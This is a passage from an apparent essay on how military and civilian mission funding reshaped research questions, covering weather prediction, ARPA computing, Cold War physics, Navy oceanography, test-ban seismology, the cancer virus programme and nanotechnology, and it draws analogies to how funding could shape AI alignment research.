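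More recent documents show the Pentagon and researchers influencing each other. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, searched 7,187 Pentagon research solicitations from 2007 to 2023 and read selected programmes closely. In 2017 and 2018, officials wrote of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and several solicitations ruled it out. By the early 2020s officials were treating AI as inevitable, though they still listed its faults. Techniques tended to appear in solicitations shortly after they became prominent in academic work, so in this respect the funder was following the researchers.

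The influence ran the other way in the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a Pentagon program for basic research. In 2016, its neuroscience topic covered both soldiers' resilience to lack of sleep and brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injury. In later years, officials wanted neuroscience mainly as a source of ideas for AI, and the interfaces to connect soldiers to AI systems. A scientist who studied recovery from injury would have found her subject missing from the solicitation, though nobody had criticised her work. Widder and colleagues call the whole process mutual enlistment. Their evidence concerns what officials asked for, and finding out what the laboratories did with the money would require a study of the contracts.

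### Forecasting the weather and promising to control it

Numerical weather prediction means calculating tomorrow's weather from the laws of physics and measurements of today's. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a book on it in 1922, before there were computers and more than twenty years before the American military took an interest. According to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, he imagined 64,000 people doing the arithmetic by hand.

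On 9 January 1946, John von Neumann and Vladimir Zworykin, both outsiders to meteorology, took a bolder proposal to the US Weather Bureau in Washington. Von Neumann was a Princeton mathematician who was developing an electronic computer, and Zworykin was a physicist at the electronics company RCA who had invented a television camera. They told the head of the bureau, his senior staff and a group of military meteorologists that the computer could be used to forecast the weather and to control it. According to *When was the use of computers for weather prediction first considered?* (2021), from SSEC, a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, the original impetus was to calculate where to set off nuclear explosions and how large they should be.

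The two goals fit together because someone who can calculate how the atmosphere will develop can also calculate how it would respond to a disturbance, and could then search for one that brings rain to one place or keeps it from another. Von Neumann hoped this might become a weapon. History of Information's *Jule Charney, Agnar Fjörtoff & John von Neumann Report the First Weather* gives the example of a drought that would ruin Soviet harvests. The Navy, the Air Force and the Weather Bureau all gave grants.

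SSEC's *Did the notion of numerical weather prediction turn out as originally expected?* (2017) concludes that weather control was the main motive and accurate forecasting a side benefit. That may be true of von Neumann and Zworykin, but it is less convincing about the meteorologists who did the work, whose profession had wanted better forecasts all along. Kristine Harper's *Weather by the Numbers*, as the bookseller NHBS describes it, disputes accounts that give von Neumann sole credit. She points to Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who founded MIT's meteorology programme, and to a group of Scandinavian meteorologists who worked with von Neumann.

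The first calculations support Harper's emphasis. From 1948 the meteorologist Jule Charney led the Princeton group, and in April 1950 they ran a forecast on ENIAC. They treated the atmosphere as a single layer of air and used one equation:

D(ζ + f)/Dt = 0

Here ζ is the spin of the air relative to the ground, f is the spin it has from the Earth's rotation, and D/Dt is the rate of change for a moving parcel of air. Under the equation, each parcel's total spin stays constant. Air that moves north in the northern hemisphere gains f, so it must lose ζ, which makes large weather systems bend and travel. The meteorologists calculated ζ from the day's observations, moved it with the wind for a short time step, recalculated the wind from the new pattern, and repeated this until they had covered 24 hours.

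The computing also took about 24 hours, so the forecast came too late to be useful, but it showed that the method worked. The equation had no terms for heat, moisture or rain, so nobody could have used it to plan a drought. It was clear from the equation that the group was learning to forecast, though someone who knew only the grant applications might have thought it was building a weapon.

By the mid-1950s three government agencies were running a joint forecasting service, which disappointed them at first. According to *The decade the forecast got good* (2026), a 24-hour forecast for the northern hemisphere still took most of the working day on the faster IBM 704. The agencies kept going because they had to issue forecasts every day and any improvement was worth having.

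Very little came of the promise to control the weather. In 1963 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, showed that tiny differences in the starting conditions of a simple model of moving air could grow until the outcomes had nothing in common. A small disturbance can therefore change the weather a great deal, but nobody can calculate far ahead what the change will be. American forces did seed clouds over South-East Asia from 1967 to 1972 to make rain fall on enemy supply routes, but the technique came from laboratory experiments on clouds and owed little to Charney's equations.

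The military agencies that hoped to control the weather had to be able to forecast it first, but they also needed forecasts for their own sake. When the hope of control faded, they still had a reason to fund the research, and it survived. Alignment research would be in a similar position if its early results, such as tests for deception might be, were useful to a funder who had stopped worrying about losing control of AI or had never worried about it.

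### Interactive computing as command and control

ARPA set up its Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962, after the Kennedy administration had pressed for better command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and issue orders. Most computer users at the time handed in a batch of punched cards and waited hours for the result. The office's first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, had already decided that this was the problem with computers. He wanted people to work with a computer directly, each at a terminal, with the machine dividing its time among them. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) describes how he made this time-sharing the centre of the office's research.

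There is good evidence that Licklider held this aim before the funding came. *Extending Interactivity* (2019) traces it to the mid-1950s, when he encountered an experimental interactive computer at Lincoln Laboratory. A study of his own working day had suggested that he spent about 85% of it on clerical tasks such as searching, calculating and plotting. In 1960 he published a paper on "man-computer symbiosis", and in an interview held by the Computer History Museum (2016) he said that he went to Washington to promote interactive computing.

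The link to command and control was a strong one, since an officer in a battle cannot wait until the next morning for an answer. Licklider made this argument in the 1960 paper itself. Historians disagree about how much he believed it. *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers* sets out three views:

- Katie Hafner and Matthew Lyon, in a popular history of the Internet, describe Licklider as pushing the office towards basic research.
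- Norberg and O'Neill quote him telling another official that ARPA should only fund work with "a good prospect" of solving problems that interested the Defense Department.
- Edwards thinks the military interest was sincere, and traces it to Licklider's wartime research on noise in battlefield communications.

The best evidence for Edwards comes from 1978. Licklider no longer ran the office, but he was still complaining that the military's worldwide command system used batch processing and that no electronic network connected its computers. If he had used the battlefield argument only to get money, he would have had little reason to keep making it.

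The directors of the office chose projects themselves, with little formality. In 1966 a later director, Bob Taylor, was annoyed at needing three terminals, with three sets of commands, to reach three ARPA computers. He proposed connecting the machines, and his superior gave him a million dollars on the spot. The resulting network, the ARPANET, was the forerunner of the Internet. Within a few years about three-quarters of its traffic was e-mail, though neither Taylor nor the Pentagon had intended it for that purpose.

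### The demand for military relevance

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes it as limiting the Defense Department to supporting research with "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Congress later softened the wording, but the pressure for relevance remained. The amendment marked a change in the funder's priority for those who had been funding general science under a military heading.

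Some officials had already responded to the new mood. Dorothy Gilford, who directed mathematical research at the Office of Naval Research until 1968, recalls in Wegman and Martinez's *A Conversation with Dorothy Gilford* (2007) that a congressman declared the honeymoon with basic research over. After that, she refused to recommend any project without a statement of its relevance to the Navy. Her branch heads were furious, especially those responsible for pure mathematics. But when the budget office tightened spending the next year, the Physics Division lost money and the Mathematics Division did not. She attributed this to the statements.

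If the mathematicians kept proving the same theorems, this was successful relabelling. But Gilford was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier, and she did not say whether her staff had rejected projects for which nobody could write a plausible statement.

In *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, Glantz and Albers (1974) studied the amendment from the university's side and found that it had changed little at Stanford. The same project often had two descriptions, one from the researcher and one in the Pentagon's records. One official explanation was that the agencies' brochures did not require academics to describe military relevance, while officials used the department's own statements to screen projects for it. A professor's project could therefore be recorded as military research even if the professor had never mentioned the military. The screening was still not harmless,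 because the Pentagon received more proposals than it could fund, and officials could select for military needs without interfering with anyone's research. Physicists and historians of physics have been the main participants in the larger dispute over whether this kind of selection distorted science as a whole.

ARPA's computing office changed its research as well as its descriptions of it. The ARPANET used packet switching, in which computers break a message into small blocks that can travel separately and join up at the other end. Under pressure to show military value, the office extended the method to radio and satellite links, which suit forces on the move. It then had several networks that could not communicate with one another. In 1974 Bob Kahn of ARPA and Vinton Cerf worked out a common set of rules for them, now called TCP/IP, which the Internet still uses. The Rosenzweig Center's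 review calls the problem they solved "military-driven". The demand for relevance, which many scientists resented, led ARPA's engineers to a better research question than the one they had started with.

It is the best example in these histories of a funder improving the research. The improvement depended on the military need being general. Anybody with two incompatible networks had the same problem as the Army, whereas few people outside the Army could have used, for example, a better way to schedule artillery.

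### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

In the 1980s DARPA tried to plan the connection between research and military use in advance through the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme costing about a billion dollars. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes its aim as advancing "machine intelligence" on several fronts at once, from faster chips and new computer designs to complete working systems. The programme was meant to give the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force a computerised "pilot's associate", and the Navy software for managing a battle.

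According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the engineer who helped DARPA choose these applications looked for ones that the planned research could plausibly deliver and that would intrigue the military services. DARPA also expected the applications to drive advances in the underlying technology, since a vehicle crossing open country would need better computer vision than anyone had.

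The plan had a weakness that one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of competing tasks. Officials can see whether a vehicle stays on the road on a given day, but cannot easily see whether its designers have learned anything general about vision. Engineers who must demonstrate the vehicle on schedule therefore have a reason to choose whatever will work on that road in that weather. Roland and Shiman titled one part of their account of the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration".

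Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist, took over DARPA's computing office in the late 1980s. According to an encyclopaedia article on the *Strategic Computing Initiative*, he thought DARPA should "surf" on the most promising technologies and that AI was not the next wave. DARPA shifted its plans towards high-performance computing, meaning very fast machines for any purpose. The grand applications did not succeed, and AI researchers went back to working separately on vision, speech and planning. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, says the programme over-promised and was left to fade into "embarrassed obscurity" in the early 1990s.

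This looks like dilution, since a programme for machine intelligence ended up favouring fast computers, although giving a precise share would require counting its contracts. The decision was probably also reasonable at the time, because parallel computers were improving quickly and AI was not. Some of the AI work proved useful after its sponsors had lost interest. The National Research Council notes that projects which miss their objectives can still make lasting contributions to knowledge. One of its examples is speech recognition, which DARPA had been funding since the early 1970s. A successful product for recognising continuous speech on personal computers appeared only in 1997, so an official judging the research after three or even ten years would have called it a failure.

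### Why some aims survived

In the successful cases, the researchers and the sponsor needed the same tool. Chemists could also use a time-sharing computer built for military officers, and farmers could use a forecast made for a fleet. Strategic Computing's vehicle was less useful as a shared tool because the work of getting it around a particular course had little other use. But a shared tool protects only the research that needs it, and Whirlwind's computer was no help to the aeronautical engineers after the project dropped the cockpit.

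Programme managers from the field made a large difference, as Licklider did for interactive computing. However, such managers protect the work they believe in rather than the field in general. Schwartz was a computer scientist, as much a part of the field as Licklider, and AI lost ground because of his expert judgement.

Loose milestones also helped. The National Research Council found that successful managers had framed projects broadly and changed them as results came in. Widder and colleagues cite research on how the Pentagon changed the culture of natural language processing by moving from "patient" funding to competition on standard tests. The contrast between ARPA in the 1960s and DARPA in the 1980s also suggests that loose milestones help, though the comparison is not clean, because time-sharing was a much easier problem than machine intelligence. Loose milestones also allowed the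 Whirlwind engineers to drop the Navy's trainer. They give freedom to whoever controls the project, who may not be the person with the original aim.

The number of funders may have mattered more than any of these, though historians have said less about it. When the Navy lost interest in Whirlwind, the Air Force took it on. Weather forecasting had three agencies behind it from the start. AI, by contrast, had received as much as 80% of its annual funding from ARPA for over two decades, by Edwards's account, so when ARPA changed its mind, there was no other funder of that size to turn to.

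Luck had a part in this. Had the Soviet test come three years later, the Navy might have closed Whirlwind before the Air Force had any use for it. Redmond and Smith report the opinion that the project was simply lucky, but they do not quite accept it. They have a point, since the engineers had a real-time computer to offer the Air Force only because they had kept building one when hardly anyone wanted it. But copying them is risky, because other groups presumably kept building too and no crisis made their work useful.

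## Physics, oceanography and seismology: did military money change the questions?

Historians can check whether the Whirlwind engineers kept to their plan because the engineers wrote it down, but a discipline has no such plan. Thousands of people decide separately what to study, what to teach and which papers to publish. Their shared idea of a good question can shift over twenty years without anyone changing their mind, because newcomers learn different things than the people they replace did. Historians have argued since 1987 about whether military money caused such a shift in American science.

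### Forman and Kevles on physics

Paul Forman, a historian at the National Museum of American History, began the argument with an article called "Behind Quantum Electronics". Kaiser (2020), a physicist and historian at MIT, went through its figures in a lecture. American spending on basic physics, the open-ended kind done mostly at universities, grew 25-fold in the 15 years from the eve of the Second World War. In 1949, 96% of the money came from defence-related agencies. Congress founded the civilian National Science Foundation the next year, yet by 1954 the defence share had risen to 98%. Both percentages count the nominally civilian Atomic Energy Commission as a defence agency because it was responsible for nuclear weapons.

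Forman argued that military money turned physics towards technique and gadgetry. Military projects had produced many of the instruments physicists used, and those instruments influenced which problems they found exciting. Physicists still believed they were free, since nobody gave them orders.

Quantum electronics, the field in Forman's title, produced the maser, which amplifies microwaves, and then the laser. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Office of Naval Research asked the physicist Charles Townes to organise a conference in 1959 on the technological uses of this kind of physics. His committee chose the name "Quantum Electronics", which placed the subject on the border between physics and engineering. The Navy's role in bringing a new field together and getting it named is good evidence of influence, though it doesn't show whether Townes would otherwise have worked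 on something else.

Forman's claim about what physicists believed is harder to support than his claim about money. Phelps and Pollard (1956), in *Physics, physicists, and security*, told readers of Physics Today that a large part of American physics research over the previous fifteen years had been related to national security. Physicists knew who was funding them, so if they deceived themselves, they did so by thinking the source of the money didn't affect which problems they chose.

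Three years after Forman, the historian Daniel Kevles gave a different account of defence funding in *Cold war and hot physics*. He agreed that defence agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but argued that physics flourished and became more diverse under them. Microelectronics grew, which the armed forces could use, and so did high-energy particle physics. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for most of the large accelerators, and by the early 1950s, Kaiser says, physicists were joking that somebody discovered a new particle every month. Most of those particles had no obvious military use, which doesn't fit well with Forman's account.

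Kevles also rejected Forman's standard of comparison. Calling physics distorted assumes an undistorted physics that would have developed if outsiders had left it alone, and Kevles thought there was no such thing. Physicists before the war also had patrons and worked with the instruments and interests of their time.

### Compared with what?

Kevles's objection counts against the idea that the military corrupted a pure science, but not against the more modest claim that physicists with a different patron would have studied different things. Testing that claim requires saying what would have replaced the military money.

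If nothing had replaced the military money, physics would have stayed closer to its pre-war budget, and almost every question would have received less. When a total grows 25-fold, even a question whose share falls by nine-tenths ends up with two and a half times its old funding. If Congress had instead given the same sum to a civilian agency, questions of no military interest would presumably have done better than they did. Defenders of the military money tend to compare it with the first case, and critics with the second.

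For the first decade after the war, the alternative to military funding was probably closer to no funding than to civilian funding. Congress had a civilian agency from 1950 and could have given it the military's research money, but did not. A large civilian budget is easier to imagine by the 1960s.

Experienced physicists were also in short supply, and their number could not grow 25-fold in 15 years as a budget can. Kaiser shows that the number of new physics doctorates grew twice as fast after the war as the number in all fields combined, but the new physicists were beginners who learned what the booming departments taught. A question could therefore lose its best researchers while its funding rose.

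The meaning of quantum theory may be an example. Physicists had argued about it in the 1920s, but during the war and the Cold War most American physicists set the philosophy aside and worked on getting results. Kaiser's history describes a small group, many of them on the margins of the profession, who took up the question again in the 1970s, after money and jobs had shrunk. The timing suggests that the boom had kept physicists away from the question. But many physicists had also spent the war building radar or the atomic bomb, and some may have come home with a taste for practical work that they would have kept whoever funded them. There is also no part of the American system that the war left unchanged to use as a comparison. Galison writes in *Physics between War and Peace* that no aspect of science funding remained unchanged.

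### The Navy's ocean

Oceanography allows a better comparison, because one sponsor cared a lot about some parts of the subject and very little about others. Before the war, the field was small and poor in the United States, and the Norwegians, British and Germans led it. Then the Navy needed to know how sound travels under water and what the sea floor looks like, to find submarines and hide its own. In *Science on a Mission*, Oreskes (2020) asks what difference this made. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, the Office of Naval Research was the only patron of American ocean research for several decades.

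Military sponsorship changed some questions in ways that benefited science. The thermocline, a layer in which water temperature changes quickly with depth, interferes with sonar. The Navy's trouble with it led to research that produced the Stommel-Arons model of how water circulates in the deepest parts of the ocean. In a review of Oreskes's book *Science on a Mission*, also titled *Science on a Mission*, the philosophers Watkins and Ohnesorge report her view that the Navy had drawn attention to something almost everyone else had ignored.

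The Navy both helped and hindered the study of the sea floor by paying for depth measurements and then classifying them. Scientists who had seen the data could not discuss them with colleagues who had not, and Oreskes thinks this slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of large moving plates. Some mapmakers got round the rules by publishing coarser maps that showed only the sea floor's overall shape.

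Marine biology fared badly under Navy funding. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin, a Navy-funded submersible, to study giant squid. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* gives this as a case where knowledge could have come much sooner if studying sea life had been a priority for the Navy. Even with Alvin, though, Aldrich might not have seen any squid.

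The effects of the neglect became clearer after the Cold War, when oceanographers needed a new purpose. They proposed to measure the warming of the ocean by timing loud pulses of sound sent across it, because temperature affects the speed of sound. Marine biologists and members of the public objected that the noise might harm whales and other mammals. The oceanographers were surprised and had no good evidence to offer in reply. They had worked with the Navy on underwater sound for decades and had hardly any professional contact with people who studied the animals. As Watkins and Ohnesorge point out, the Navy had also had little reason to pay for research on whether its equipment was harming marine life.

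### Painting projects blue or white

Navy-funded scientists used to joke about "bluewashing" their proposals, which meant relabelling work they wanted to do anyway as militarily important. Oreskes thinks many of them did the reverse. They worked on problems that mattered to the Navy and later described the work as pure curiosity, or "painted it white".

Her main example is the submersible Alvin. Oreskes found that the Navy had it built for underwater warfare and rescue, although popular accounts say that scientists wanted it to look for hot springs on the deep sea floor. Alvin spent three years on strategic missions before oceanographers could use it for their own research, and at first they showed no interest in using it. They did eventually find hot springs, along with animals that live without sunlight.

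She suggests several reasons why scientists would misremember this. They thought basic science was the better kind, and they wanted others to trust them. Many also shared the Navy's anti-communism, so its priorities seemed like common sense to them and they would not have noticed any pressure.

Some scientists at Woods Hole, one of the main oceanographic institutions, did notice. A group including Henry Stommel protested that the Navy had too much influence and that the institution was drifting away from basic science. Its director, Paul Fye, told the National Science Foundation in 1959 that reliance on military projects had "invariably influenced to some degree the direction of the research itself". But Fye was asking for money at the time, so he had a reason to tell a civilian agency that military funding was not enough.

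Briscoe, an oceanographer who later managed research programmes for the Office of Naval Research, makes this point about the letter in a hostile review. He had worked down the hallway from Stommel, and says that the military never once told Stommel what to do. His other objections are more general:

- Research can be basic and useful at once. The Navy could fund work because it might be useful without directing it.
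- No funder can pay for everything. Aldrich's squid is the main example of an unfunded proposal that Briscoe could find in the book, and every agency turns proposals down.
- Secrecy and direction are different problems. Briscoe accepts that classified maps held science back, but that is no evidence that the Navy chose the questions.
- The Navy did its own relabelling. In the early 1970s Briscoe and his colleagues found a document on the "military relevance" of projects that the Navy had already funded. Officials had made up the descriptions, which contained things the scientists had never proposed.

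Briscoe is a former official defending his old employer, but his last point agrees with what Glantz and Albers found at Stanford in the same period, and it suggests that many individual projects went ahead unchanged. His remark about funding everything is a weaker defence, because if one agency supplies nearly all the money, researchers whose proposals it rejects have nowhere else to apply. Briscoe himself recalls that the National Science Foundation had little money in the 1950s and decided not to fund anything the Navy was funding.

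He also describes how the Navy influenced scientists without instructing them. It let them choose what to study, but he writes that it was acceptable to "expose them to problem areas about which little is known". He considers this the genius of the system. Oreskes would probably accept the description but add that the Navy never exposed scientists to subjects outside its own interests, such as squid.

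The reviewers for Issues in Science and Technology and the Navy's former manager wanted Oreskes's book to cover more than the scientists' side. She had decided against seeking a security clearance because it would have let the military censor the book. The least certain part of her account is therefore what Navy officials thought they were buying.

### Seismology and the test ban

In the late 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain discussed a ban on nuclear tests. Inspectors could detect explosions in the air or the sea fairly easily, but they would have to rely on seismology, the study of waves that travel through the Earth, to detect deep underground tests, and seismologists were not ready. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical side of the negotiations, describes a science practised at a few tens of institutions,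 which kept their records on paper and rarely shared them.

Seismologists had difficulty telling a bomb from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the first movement is upwards at some stations and downwards at others. To use this test, seismologists need many stations with instruments they can trust. Somebody who swaps a few wires can make an upward movement look like a downward one, and so pass off an explosion as an earthquake.

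In 1959 a government panel under Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, which until then had received about $0.7 million a year in national support. Congress provided the money, and ARPA ran the programme as Project Vela. Its seismological part, Vela Uniform, paid for a worldwide network of about 120 stations with identical, calibrated instruments, among other things. Anyone could buy copies of the records cheaply.

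About ten earthquakes a day were as strong as the first contained American underground test, so a network able to detect a test that size had to record a vast number of earthquakes. The measurements that distinguish explosions from earthquakes also show which way the rock slipped. In the 1960s seismologists used them to determine how the plates were moving, and the results became important support for plate tectonics. Kai-Henrik Barth, who published a history of seismology's transformation in 2003, thought the network's significance for research could hardly be overestimated.

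What would have happened without military money is clearer for seismology than for physics or oceanography. The agency stopped paying for the network in 1967, a plan to move it to the Commerce Department stalled in Congress, and routine maintenance stopped. The US Geological Survey took over the stations in 1973 and ran them on less money. Civilian agencies struggled to maintain a network that had already helped to transform their science, so they would hardly have built one from nothing in 1961. Without Vela, earthquake research would have continued and geologists would still have had other evidence for moving plates, but the seismological evidence would probably have come later.

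The sponsor's needs still affected which waves seismologists studied. A diplomatic obstacle kept American scientists from having stations inside the Soviet Union, so for decades they concentrated on signals that had travelled more than 2,000 kilometres. Signals are strongest within about 1,000 kilometres of the source. Richards and Zavales wrote in 1996 that returning to these nearer signals had become more important, since a new treaty might allow stations inside the countries being monitored.

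### Questions and answers

A sponsor can choose the research question and still not get the answer it wants. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. This was a powerful argument against a ban on nuclear testing. By the early 1970s, after a decade of research funded largely by the Pentagon, seismologists put the number at about zero.

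Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, describe a similar case from social science. The military funded interviews with Soviet refugees, and the researchers concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Heyck and Kaiser infer from this and other studies that the source of the money did not determine the results.

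Politics can influence scientists' technical judgments when evidence is scarce. *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes a technical conference in the late 1950s at which Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and the handling of data. They had very few underground explosions to argue from. Alignment research partly shares this weakness, since nobody can yet test the far more capable systems it is most concerned with.

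### Drift in a project and drift in a field

Stommel's research looks sound on its own, and the use of Alvin shifted from the Navy's purpose towards the scientists'. Yet American oceanographers as a group ended the Cold War knowing a great deal about underwater sound and little about its effects on whales. Briscoe's claim that nobody gave orders is compatible with Oreskes's claim that the field acquired a blind spot. The Navy only had to hire and equip more people for some questions than for others, because after twenty years those people were the professors and reviewers.

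The same could happen to alignment research funded as security research. Even if every grant holder did exactly what she proposed, the field might come to treat resistance to attackers as its central problem because the jobs were there. Auditing individual grants would not reveal this shift.

Asking the scientists would not settle it either. Watkins and Ohnesorge argue that a dominant funder can change what researchers say about their own motives, as the story of Alvin suggests. It is better to compare neighbouring subjects and to look at what people choose to study after the funding ends. Rejected proposals are also useful, if someone keeps them, but they will always understate the effect. A young biologist who heard in 1965 that the Navy was not interested in squid would probably not have written a proposal.

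## Research funded on a civilian promise: cancer viruses, nanotechnology and the Human Brain Project

The Navy had its own uses for oceanography and could tell whether its sonar worked. Governments also fund science because someone has promised the public a particular result, often before anyone knows whether it is possible. If the promised result doesn't arrive, the programme may keep its name and budget, and someone has to decide what research it now covers.

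### A vaccine against cancer

In 1964 the US National Cancer Institute started the Special Virus Leukemia Program, later renamed the Special Virus Cancer Program. Dizikes (2019), in *Book examines the circuitous history behind the investigation of cancer*, reports that the institute spent more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars on cancer viruses over the next 15 years, which is more than the Human Genome Project later cost.

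Scientists had good reason to suspect that viruses could cause cancer. Peyton Rous had shown in 1911 that a virus could give chickens tumours, and Ludwik Gross had shown in 1953 that one could give mice leukaemia. The evidence about people was much weaker. The accepted way to prove that a virus causes a disease was to infect a healthy subject with it, which nobody could ethically do with a suspected human cancer virus, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Search for Cancer Viruses 1966* (2019).

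Robin Scheffler, a historian at MIT, searched medical journals and congressional testimony for the discovery that had persuaded the government to spend so much, but he told the Cancer History Project that he couldn't find one. In that interview and in his book *A Contagious Cause* (2019), he gives a largely political explanation. The polio vaccine had recently arrived, sooner than most experts expected. Mary Lasker, who had campaigned for national health insurance and lost, turned to seeking federal money for medical research. Carl Baker, who led the virus programme, liked to count off at meetings how many people had died of cancer in the past few minutes.

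In *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, Baker writes that in about 1959 officials aimed to find out whether viruses caused any human tumours and, if so, whether vaccines could prevent them. That aim served both the virologists, who wanted to know how viruses make cells cancerous, and Congress, which wanted to prevent cancer. It also made the uncertainty clear. By Scheffler's account, the "if" later became a "when", and officials began preparing for every stage up to mass production of a vaccine before anyone had found a virus to vaccinate against.

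They did this through contracts. A grant pays for research a scientist has proposed, whereas under a contract the government specifies what it wants. Officials at the institute therefore had much more say over the work than an ordinary programme officer would.

### The Zinder committee

Many biologists outside the programme disliked this arrangement, and in 1973 the institute's advisory board asked nine scientists, chaired by the geneticist Norton Zinder, to review it. The Cancer Letter printed their findings in March 1974 in *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*. The programme had distributed $42 million in a year through 131 contracts, an average of about $320,000 each, while the institute's ordinary virology grants came to $7 million for 100 projects, an average of $70,000. Judging by totals in another issue, the contracts took about a tenth of the institute's cancer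 budget.

Most of the people who reviewed the contracts also held contracts, and until June 1973 contractors often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. Zinder's group wrote that the programme's targets had become fuzzy since 1964 while its funding kept growing, so that it seemed to have become "an end in itself".

The committee thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers, and it did not object to the research subject or the amount of funding. But it wanted to end every contract within three years, let anyone compete for the money, and give outside scientists a majority in the groups that chose projects.

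In a reply reprinted by the Cancer History Project, the institute pointed out that Congress had ordered it to find out whether viruses caused human cancer and to develop a way to prevent it. A contract was the legal means of buying specified work. The institute also denied supporting a small clique, since the contracts paid for about 600 professionals and 230 trainees.

The outsiders wanted access to the money, and the officials wanted to keep control of it. But the complaint about vague targets was valid whoever made it, because nobody had agreed on what result would count as failure. Researchers could therefore treat each negative finding as a reason to look harder.

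### Oncogenes instead of a virus

Some negative findings did change people's minds. In a memoir of the virologist *Steve Oroszlan*, a colleague recalls surveying cancer patients for adenoviruses, which cause tumours in newborn hamsters, and finding nothing. The group's funding was for that specific purpose, so it needed a new subject quickly and moved to retroviruses, which copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. Robert Huebner, one of the programme's leaders, supported the group even when its work seemed outside his own interests.

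In 1969 Huebner and his colleague George Todaro suggested that people might inherit viral cancer genes, which lie dormant until something such as radiation switches them on. This would explain why nobody could find an infectious human cancer virus. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus then led a team that looked for the origin of the cancer-causing gene in Rous's chicken virus. In 1976 they reported that healthy chickens carry almost the same gene, which the virus had evidently picked up from a chicken cell. Biologists call such genes oncogenes, and faults in them can cause cancer without any virus.

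Scheffler and Aviles (2022) argue in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* that the search for a cancer virus contributed directly to the oncogene theory, which didn't need a virus to explain cancer. Historians have often treated the theory as a clean break with the virus programme. The programme had paid for standard viruses, animals and cell lines at a time when, as Baker recalls, laboratories were often working with contaminated or mislabelled cells. This goal drift was good because researchers could trace the change of aim to an experiment.

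The programme's defenders also credit it with preparing scientists to recognise the AIDS virus. Many of these defenders ran the programme or built careers on its results, so their praise should be discounted somewhat. Abir-Am's (2020) review, *Robin W. Scheffler, A Contagious Cause*, doubts that these benefits justify the programme. The money might have gone to better treatment or to studying environmental causes of cancer, and what the programme built helped molecular biology more clearly than it helped medicine.

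Scheffler supports her doubt with an episode from 1978, the year the programme ended, when the institute's director asked a group of eminent scientists to assess the war on cancer. Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the hepatitis B virus, thought a vaccine against it might prevent liver cancer. David Baltimore, a leading molecular biologist, objected that nobody understood how the infection caused the cancer, and that even preventing every case in Africa would not meet the institute's mandate to deal with cancer in the United States. The hepatitis B vaccine became one of the most valuable cancer vaccines in the world. Americans had funded the programme to get a cancer vaccine, but when one came within reach, some of the scientists advising the institute did not recognise it as what the programme had been for.

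### Nanotechnology and Eric Drexler

The engineer K. Eric Drexler set out his aim in *Engines of Creation* (1986), 14 years before the American government's big nanotechnology programme. He imagined "assemblers", machines far too small to see that would hold molecules in position and make them react exactly where a designer wanted. Factories using such machines could make almost anything cheaply. Drexler called this molecular manufacturing, and warned that governments could use it to make weapons in huge quantities and that assemblers able to copy themselves might escape and consume the living world. One small group was thus both promoting a technology and warning that it could cause a catastrophe, much as some AI researchers have done since.

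A Japanese engineer coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for precise machining, but Drexler made it famous. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, under which federal agencies coordinate their nanotechnology research. Officials defined the field mainly by size, as work on structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) that have useful properties because they are so small. This definition included chemists who made tiny catalyst particles, even if they had never heard of Drexler's assemblers.

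Chemists and materials scientists could join the field without changing their experiments. Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for helping to discover buckyballs (hollow cages of 60 carbon atoms) in 1985, became the initiative's leading scientific spokesman. In *Nano-Hype* (2006), the communication scholar David Berube concluded that much of what people sold as nanotechnology was ordinary materials science under a new description. Agencies could relabel their work too. The initiative's budget is the sum of what each agency reports as nanotechnology, so it rises when officials reclassify an old project as well as when they fund a new one. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the growth came from relabelling.

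In nanotechnology, work on present materials gained from excitement about a distant future, which is the reverse of near-term framing. Cynthia Selin's *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) describes how futuristic promises gave the word its appeal, and how its users then pulled it towards things that laboratories could already make. The historian Cyrus Mody also finds that the field's futurist roots affected how its proponents defined it. The New Atlantis (2004) went further and argued that legislators discussing nanotechnology's industrial potential had Drexler's factories in mind, not stain-resistant trousers. The magazine sympathised with Drexler, and it is hard to prove what legislators were thinking, but if the claim is right, Drexler's vision raised money that went to other people.

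### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

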